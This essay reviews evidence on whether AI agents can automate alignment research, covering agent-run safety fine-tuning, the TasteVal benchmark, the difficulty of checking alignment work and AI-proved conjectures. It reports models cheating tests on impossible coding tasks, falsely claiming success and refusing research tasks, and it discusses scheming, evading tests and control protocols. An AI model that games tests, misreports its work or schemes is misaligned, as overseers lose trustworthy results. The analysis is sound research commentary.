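A company that automates alignment research would probably use its current model to help align the next one, which may be more capable. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The early version had been trained on some alignment-related examples but had not received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures together, and it could only create training data, not change the training method.

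In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65 percent of the safety gap, as measured by Petri, compared with 72 percent for the released Claude Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 examples, which the agent had built from simple templates and public datasets.

This is the strongest evidence so far that agents can do useful alignment work on a leading model, but it does not mean that 2,400 examples could replace the usual training. The agent was trying to improve the same Petri score the researchers used to judge the result, and they reported its best attempt. Anthropic's usual training must cover many behaviors besides these ten. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

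### Did a small literature hold the agents back?

The agents mostly refined published methods. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposed methods used one known technique, which trains a model on its own answers from situations where it did not flatter the user. For power seeking, 95 percent of the methods trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. For jailbreaks, the agents combined training on safe answers with a published way of changing the internal signal that makes a model refuse.

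One interpretation is that a small literature was enough. A few papers told the agents roughly what to do about sycophancy, and they made the technique work better by using general knowledge of machine learning. The researchers tested which parts of this knowledge mattered by limiting the methods the agents could use:

| Methods allowed for sycophancy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on example answers | 4.5% |
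| The same, plus matching a teacher's probabilities | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

In the second row, the teacher is a copy of the model, and training makes the model's probabilities under pressure from a user more like the copy's without that pressure. The best unrestricted method also changed the copy's internal activity to make it less sycophantic before using it as the teacher. Researchers use both techniques for many purposes besides alignment. The table describes one run of each kind on one small model, but the first two results are far enough apart to suggest that the training technique mattered.

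Reading the literature may have helped too, just as reading the right page helps models with rare facts. In runs without internet access, agents with a literature review closed 29.4 percent of the sycophancy gap, and agents without one closed 20.7 percent. A small literature might even be an advantage here, because a few agents can read most of what is relevant. But the evidence is weak, since each figure again comes from a single run. Agents with both a review and the internet closed only 23.3 percent of the gap, and there is no obvious reason internet access should make them worse. The researchers say that repeated runs of the same kind differed by more than these results do.

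The other interpretation is that the agents succeeded because they relied on existing literature. All ten failures already had benchmarks and published remedies. An agent that is good at refining known remedies could do well on all ten and still fail on a problem that nobody has a promising approach to, such as designing an agent that lets people switch it off. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about three case studies at the organization Arcadia Impact, similarly reports that separate runs on the same problem settled on the same strategies and failed in the same ways.

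The agents could move further from published work when they had to. In two extra runs, on sycophancy and power seeking, the researchers allowed only methods that an AI judge rated surprising enough. On a scale of 1 to 100, the novelty of the winning methods rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The new winners did at least as well on the benchmarks as the earlier ones. In the Petri tests, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the old one, but the new method for sycophancy was worse.

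The human ideas were no more original by this measure, with novelty scores of 36 and 41. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were very similar. Both trained the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. Staying close to published work may therefore be a sensible way for both people and agents to improve a benchmark score in a limited time.

Both interpretations fit the results. Together they suggest that a small literature is enough when it contains a workable method and a reliable way to measure progress. Neither study tested agents without these. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that errors may go unnoticed in alignment research that is hard for people to judge.

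### AI research tasks outside alignment

The closest comparison with capabilities research is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well models choose experiments and learn from the results on eight open-ended AI research tasks. To separate these skills from programming ability, it gave every model and human expert the same assistant, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, to write code and run experiments. Each attempt could use one GPU for up to 40 hours.

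The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent between 4 and 16 hours reading about the subject before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. The measure is how much computing time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

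efficiency = expert's GPU hours / model's GPU hours

For example, a model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has an efficiency of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results differed greatly between tasks. The researchers compared recent models with Claude Opus 5.0, then converted the results into comparisons with the expert. Opus 5.5 had a smaller advantage in the quality of its final results, which were about 14 percent better than the best expert's, measured from a weak starting solution. An attempt cost an average of $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

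This comparison is fairer than those in the Anthropic studies because the experts could run experiments and revise their ideas with the same computing budget as the models. The researchers also compared the model's typical performance over six attempts per task with the best human attempt, which favors the humans.

The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. Models still have some weaknesses as researchers. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

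The tasks are secret to keep them out of training data, but Jaffe and Sherburn name some of the subjects. Most concern capabilities: selecting pretraining data, pretraining language models and fine-tuning them. Aligning models against adversarial prompts is a safety subject, similar to the work on jailbreaks in the August study. Modeling human preferences could count as either, since developers use it to make models both more useful and safer. The list is partial, so there may be other safety tasks.

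The researchers also don't publish the models' efficiency on each named subject, so outsiders can't tell whether Opus 5.5 did better at capabilities or at safety. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, and the researchers don't say which. If it was the one on adversarial prompts, the model's result may include no safety research. The refusal doesn't prove that the task was about safety, because another model, Claude Fable 5.0, refused most of the tasks, after which the researchers left it out.

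TasteVal helps explain why agents in the alignment studies stayed close to published work. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 final solutions by 18 AI models. Some followed an existing recipe, some combined several published techniques, and a few changed a technique in an important way. None contained a major component new to the literature. None of the human experts' solutions did either; 72 percent combined published techniques and 20 percent followed an existing recipe. Most of the named tasks concern capabilities, so the agents relied on known methods even where the literature is large. Their reliance on known methods in alignment research is therefore not good evidence that a small literature limited them.

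Clear feedback also seems to matter. Jaffe and Sherburn made harder versions of four tasks by hiding how they would score the solutions, which forced models to build their own tests. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts could see the scoring, so the lower figures don't compare models and people under the same conditions. But if the effect is real, agents could do worse in any field where progress is hard to measure, even one with a large literature.

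No published study appears to have tested the same agents on alignment and capabilities tasks that were equally difficult and equally easy to score. Combining the scores from the three studies can't provide that comparison, because they measure different things. The 0.97 in the April study is a share of a gap between two small models, while the 2.3 in TasteVal is a ratio of computing times. The agents also ran on different models, and the people they competed against had very different opportunities to test their ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn could make a rough comparison by publishing separate results for their safety and capabilities tasks, but with so few tasks, differences in difficulty could easily hide a real difference between the fields or create a false one.

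## Does the size of the literature predict how well AI can do alignment research?

On present evidence, the size of the alignment literature predicts little about how well AI can do alignment research. A small literature probably makes a model worse at recalling earlier alignment work. But running experiments uses skills that models learn from much larger literatures, and AI has recently proved major theorems in small fields of mathematics. Alignment research is also hard to check, which may be a more serious obstacle than the shortage of text about it.

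### The argument in four steps

The case for expecting AI to do worse at alignment research than at capabilities research runs as follows:

1. Models are less competent with material that has low exposure.
2. Alignment has low exposure compared with capabilities.
3. Research depends on the kind of competence that falls with exposure.
4. Therefore AI will be worse at alignment research than at capabilities research.

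Strong evidence links exposure to competence at recalling facts. The evidence about skills is more mixed, since newer models can handle uncommon ciphers by reasoning before they answer, and the strongest can write programs in esoteric languages if they can run their code. The argument is therefore best supported if "competence" means what a model knows without looking anything up.

Alignment research probably makes up a small share of training text, but nobody has measured it. Developers could raise that share, as they do for mathematics, although a small field has less text to start from.

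The weakest step in the argument is the claim that research depends on the kind of competence that falls when there is less training data. Most of the work in a research project is not recall, and an agent with a search tool can look up much of what it does not remember.

### A 17-point penalty

If safety is 2 percent of AI research, AI research as a whole has a literature 50 times larger. For the largest BLOOM model in 2022, accuracy on trivia rose by about 10 points for every tenfold increase in relevant documents. Combining the two gives

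penalty = 10 × log₁₀(50) ≈ 17 percentage points

The result depends on which topics count as alignment. The six closest topics make up 0.8 percent of the conference papers that Silva counted, or about one in 120, which would mean a loss of 21 points. Counting only agent foundations would mean a loss of 33 points.

We can infer little about research from these figures. The slope describes documents per fact, and a smaller field usually has fewer facts as well as fewer documents. Suppose capabilities research has 100,000 papers on 10,000 findings, and alignment research has 2,000 papers on 200 findings. The first literature is 50 times larger, but both have ten papers per finding, so the slope predicts that a model will know a typical finding equally well in either field. Citation counts suggest this is plausible, since the average article on safety, broadly defined, has more citations than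 the average AI article. A small field is still at some disadvantage, because fewer papers repeat its basic terms and ideas.

The slope is also out of date. In the more recent study by Smith and colleagues, the size of a topic made almost no difference to the largest model's scores.

Even a correct figure for recall would not convert directly into research ability, because a 17-point drop in recall could reduce research performance by much more than 17 points or by almost nothing. Suppose a project requires five separate facts. A model that recalls each with a probability of 0.90 will recall all five 59 percent of the time (0.90⁵). If the probability is 0.73, it will recall all five only 21 percent of the time. But if the model can search for the facts, the difference may almost disappear.

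### Three parts of one project

Researchers might want to find out whether a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity, can detect when the model is lying. They would have to find earlier work, run the experiment and judge what the result shows.

Exposure should matter most for finding earlier work. A model that relies on memory will know the famous papers but miss many obscure or recent ones, and a large share of alignment papers are recent. Searching helps a great deal, but an agent has to know what to search for. If the best argument against a kind of probe is in a forum post that uses different terminology, an agent may miss it and repeat an old mistake.

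Running the experiment should depend very little on exposure to alignment. Training and testing a small classifier is routine in machine learning.

Common programming habits can occasionally cause trouble in alignment research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py". The name could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. They attribute such mistakes to differences between how agents and people think. Another possible cause is that the agent saw many descriptive file names in training, since they are good practice in nearly all other programming.

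Judging the result is harder to classify. Suppose the probe detects 95 percent of the lies in the test. The researchers told the model to tell those lies, and a model that lied without being told to might show different internal activity. If researchers do not know how reassuring the 95 percent is, an agent could not learn this from more papers about probes. The agent could still learn which objections to raise, so exposure may help somewhat.

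A small field can also lack examples of good judgment to train on. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) points out that alignment is young and has few examples of excellent work and few experts who can give feedback. This is a better version of the argument from a small literature because it concerns training in how to do research, which a search tool can't replace, rather than how often a fact appears in pretraining data. Carlsmith says that people will have to create the missing data and that the shortage could be a fundamental barrier. He spends much more of the essay on another obstacle, the difficulty of evaluating the work.

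### Work that is hard to check

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it:

- **Work scored by a metric:** a single number shows whether a change helped. Capabilities researchers can measure how well a model predicts web text, and alignment researchers can measure how often it flatters users.
- **Normal science:** researchers run experiments, test predictions and debate what the results mean. Carlsmith puts most experimental alignment research here, along with biology, physics and some capabilities research.
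- **Conceptual research:** people can only think about a claim and argue over it. Examples include theories of how AI systems might become dangerous and overall arguments that a system is safe.

This division depends on how people can check a claim, not on how abstract it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it does not count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because it made predictions that physicists could test. He thinks people have a good record of judging normal science and a much weaker one in philosophy, politics and predictions about the distant future, where disagreements can last indefinitely.

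Carlsmith therefore worries most about conceptual alignment research, though he leaves open whether AI will find it harder. In 2025 he already thought the leading models were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and conceptual work doesn't have to wait for slow experiments.

Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. They worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. If developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people do not notice.

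Some argue that alignment research involves more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research does. A capabilities researcher can usually measure what matters with a benchmark. An alignment researcher may want to know whether a very capable system would cause serious harm if it had the chance, but cannot safely give it that chance. The researcher has to use indirect tests and judge how much they show.

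*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a 2026 post by Charlie Griffin, also of the institute, illustrates the difference with an AI system that makes investments. Its developers could test it with virtual money and then with real money, getting more direct feedback as they accept more financial and legal risk. Similarly, even if nobody can tell at first whether a capabilities idea is good, it eventually either improves benchmark scores or doesn't. The equivalent test for alignment would be to release a system more capable than people and see whether it causes a catastrophe.

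### Ten papers with one shared assumption

Even if every study is sound, people could combine the results badly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers by AI agents, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. Treating the papers as independent would be a mistake if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave.

A hypothetical example shows how large the mistake could be. Suppose each result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. Ten independent results would favor safety by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. Someone who began with even odds would then put the probability of scheming at about 0.1 percent.

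Now suppose that the shared assumption has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming model would produce the same results as a safe one. The probability of scheming becomes

P(scheming | results) = (0.1 + 0.9/1,024) / (1 + 0.1 + 0.9/1,024) ≈ 0.09

The risk is about 9 percent, more than 90 times the first estimate, although none of the results has changed. More papers of the same kind would barely reduce the risk.

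Copies of one model share parameters and training data, so their mistakes are more likely to coincide than those of human researchers, who also share assumptions. The copies can also produce far more papers than people can check. In most sciences, later experiments expose shared mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not have the chance to discover theirs if a mistaken assessment leads a company to deploy a dangerous system.

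This argument is about future systems, and the paper includes no experiment comparing undetected errors in human and AI research. The argument also applies equally to large and small literatures. Some of the paper's evidence about current models comes from programming, one of the subjects with the most training text. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of attempts. Low exposure to programming text is unlikely to have caused either behavior.

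### How far metrics can go

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, expects agents to do a great deal without first solving the problem of fuzzy tasks. His post *Alignment is not solved* (2026) lists areas in which researchers can already measure progress, including weak-to-strong supervision and control, where they can have models attack the safeguards. For finished models, they can use automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke misbehavior and another judges the result.

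Leike calls auditing a very imperfect measure of alignment, but the best one available. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a lot between May and November 2025. He also reports that fairly simple additions to the training data reduced one kind of harmful behavior by agents to essentially zero.

Leike suggests writing a scoring guide where no metric exists, and revising it until agents can no longer exploit it easily. He says agents that are poor at judging which experiments are worth running could run many and repeat the most interesting ones. He adds that his team spends only a very small part of its time on such judgments, so automating the engineering alone would help enormously.

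Time is a poor measure of importance, however. A researcher might choose a question in an hour and spend a month on the experiments, and the month is wasted if the question was bad. A reader commenting on the post also objects that judgment is hard to separate from the rest of the work. An agent that writes code constantly decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and nobody can check every decision. Leike himself says his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite working on them for much of the year.

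In its August study, Anthropic used a benchmark to determine whether each method worked, so the agents did not have to persuade a fallible human judge. It contrasts the ten failures in that study with problems that are harder to supervise, such as finding information that a model has learned but does not include in its answers.

Carlsmith hopes that progress on measurable problems will help with the others. Agents that are good at experimental research could test ways of checking arguments, such as having two models debate a claim in front of a human judge. If some of these methods prove reliable, people could use them to evaluate conceptual research.

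Griffin thinks the disagreement depends largely on whether experiments on today's models reveal much about systems more capable than people. If they do, agents that improve benchmark scores could do much of the important work. If they don't, agents could make rapid progress on every benchmark and still leave the main problem unsolved. A larger literature would not change either outcome unless it contained better ways to test the claims.

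### Small literatures in mathematics

One way to separate the two explanations is to look at specialized mathematics, where some topics have small literatures but a computer can check the answers. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how hard it is to calculate certain expressions.

The conjecture compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. If the rows of a 2 × 2 table are (a, b) and (c, d), its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. Despite the similarity, computers can calculate the determinant of a large table efficiently, while the best known method for the permanent needs roughly twice as many steps each time the table grows by one row and one column. The proofs show that no method that uses only addition and multiplication can calculate the permanent efficiently.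 According to Anthropic's proof, the number of steps for a table with n rows must be at least about

2^(c · (log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c. An efficient method would need at most n^k steps for some fixed k, which is the same as 2^(k · log n) with logarithms to base 2. Since (log n)^(4/3) grows faster than log n, the required number of steps eventually exceeds n^k, whatever k is.

The specialized literature on this problem includes geometric complexity theory, a program that uses advanced geometry and algebra to separate the permanent from the determinant. Neither proof uses it, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both end with diagonalization, which means constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson calls it "the oldest trick in the book". In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026),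 Lance Fortnow explains that Anthropic's proof also adapts an existing tool, Strassen's asymptotic spectrum.

Aaronson describes one of the proofs' main steps as highly nontrivial. But the models combined older, more general techniques with new ideas and did not need the most specialized work on the problem. Mathematics as a whole is very common in training data.

AI has also produced constructions that seem to have no close precedent. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is as hard to improve even slightly on the approximate solutions from a standard method as it is to solve some of the hardest problems in computer science. In Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, says the proof uses a "completely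 new bizarre code". A code here is a redundant way of writing a solution that lets a few spot checks reveal errors.

Moshkovitz also found the paper's citations "often irrelevant and confusing". The paper mentioned earlier work without explaining how the proof could use it despite known impossibility results. One would expect this if exposure matters more for placing research in its literature than for solving the problem, although poor writing could also explain it.

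### How small are these literatures?

There appears to be no published count of papers on either conjecture, but the numbering of papers on ECCC, an online archive for research on computational complexity, gives a rough idea of the size of the whole field. A paper posted there on November 23, 2026, was number 339 for the year. Silva counted 1,282 safety papers in 2025 at ten conferences alone. By this very rough comparison, the archive receives about a quarter as many papers on all of complexity theory as Silva counted on safety, and each conjecture accounts for only some of them.

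However, many papers on complexity never appear in the archive, and both conjectures are famous. Surveys, lectures and textbooks have explained VP and VNP for decades. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumors of the AI proof, so the field was active. A model has probably read far more about these conjectures than about many ideas in conceptual alignment research.

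The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, proposed in 2009, is a narrower example. It implies that quantum computers do not have a very large advantage on a certain class of yes-or-no problems when the input is random. In 2019 Aaronson wrote about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong. He reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that AI has now proved the conjecture.

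These are successes that people noticed, so they don't show how often AI fails on small subjects. OpenAI's October release solved 372 major open problems, less than 10 percent of those the AI received, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), so it must have received more than 3,700. If the solved problems had larger literatures than the unsolved ones, that would be evidence for a frequency effect in research, though more famous problems may also be harder.

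A large literature does not guarantee success. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, is far better known than either conjecture. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow calls it the biggest open problem in mathematics and does not expect AI to settle it soon. He says that even the proof of VP ≠ VNP gives no technique strong enough to settle it.

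The proofs of VP ≠ VNP and the Unique Games Conjecture come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Aaronson wrote in October that almost no human had yet understood any of OpenAI's new proofs. A check like Lean's lets people trust a mathematical result before they understand it. An argument that an AI system is safe has no equivalent check, because even flawless logic could start from a false assumption about how the system will behave.

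These results are strong evidence that a small literature does not by itself prevent AI from doing original research, but they tell us little about conceptual alignment research, where both the literature and the methods for checking results are weak.

### Where the explanations disagree

Suppose agents turned out to be worse at alignment research than at capabilities research. Some changes should narrow the gap if the main cause were low exposure to alignment research in training, but would make little difference if the main cause were the difficulty of checking the work.

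| Change or comparison | If low exposure is the cause | If difficulty of checking is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Agents receive all the relevant papers | The gap shrinks | The gap remains |
| Models become larger and store rarer facts | The gap shrinks | The gap remains or grows |
| Researchers add a reliable score but no papers | Little changes | The gap shrinks |
| Philosophy, with a large literature but few clear tests | AI does well | AI does badly |
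| Specialized mathematics, with small literatures but reliable checks | AI does badly | AI does well |

The results in mathematics suggest that how hard work is to check predicts AI performance better than the size of the literature does. Philosophy could provide the opposite test, since it has a large literature but few clear ways to check an answer, though this also makes it hard to tell how well AI does there. Human experts could grade the work without knowing who wrote it, but they often disagree with one another.

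Giving a model the relevant papers is the most direct way to test whether low exposure limits its alignment research. For single facts, giving a model the right page nearly removes the difference between common and rare subjects. No published study appears to have tried this with matched alignment and capabilities projects. If the papers closed the gap between the two kinds of project, low exposure would be the likely cause, but a remaining gap wouldn't rule it out, because reading about a skill may not replace practice. Models learned the rare programming language Gleam better from further training on code than from documentation in the prompt. Researchers could therefore also train a model further on the alignment literature to see whether that helps.

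Comparing older and newer models would provide different evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has asked researchers to build a benchmark for the quality of research advice and show that scores on it do not simply follow the general progress that comes from more computing power and RL on checkable tasks. Larger models know more rare facts, so low exposure would be a poor explanation for weakness at a skill that did not improve with size.

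Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing a model on research projects that ended after its training data was collected. Researchers know how each project turned out and the model does not, so they can score its judgment on questions that were unclear at the time. If the test included both alignment and capabilities projects, they could also look at what kinds of mistakes the model makes. If the problem is low exposure, the model should miss papers, misuse terms and propose methods that someone has already tried. If the problem is that the work is hard to check, the model should produce well-informed work whose conclusions go beyond the evidence.

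Both explanations predict poor results in conceptual alignment research, so those results alone would not show which is right. Experimental alignment research is more informative because researchers can keep the subject the same while changing which papers an agent can read and how clearly it can see its score.
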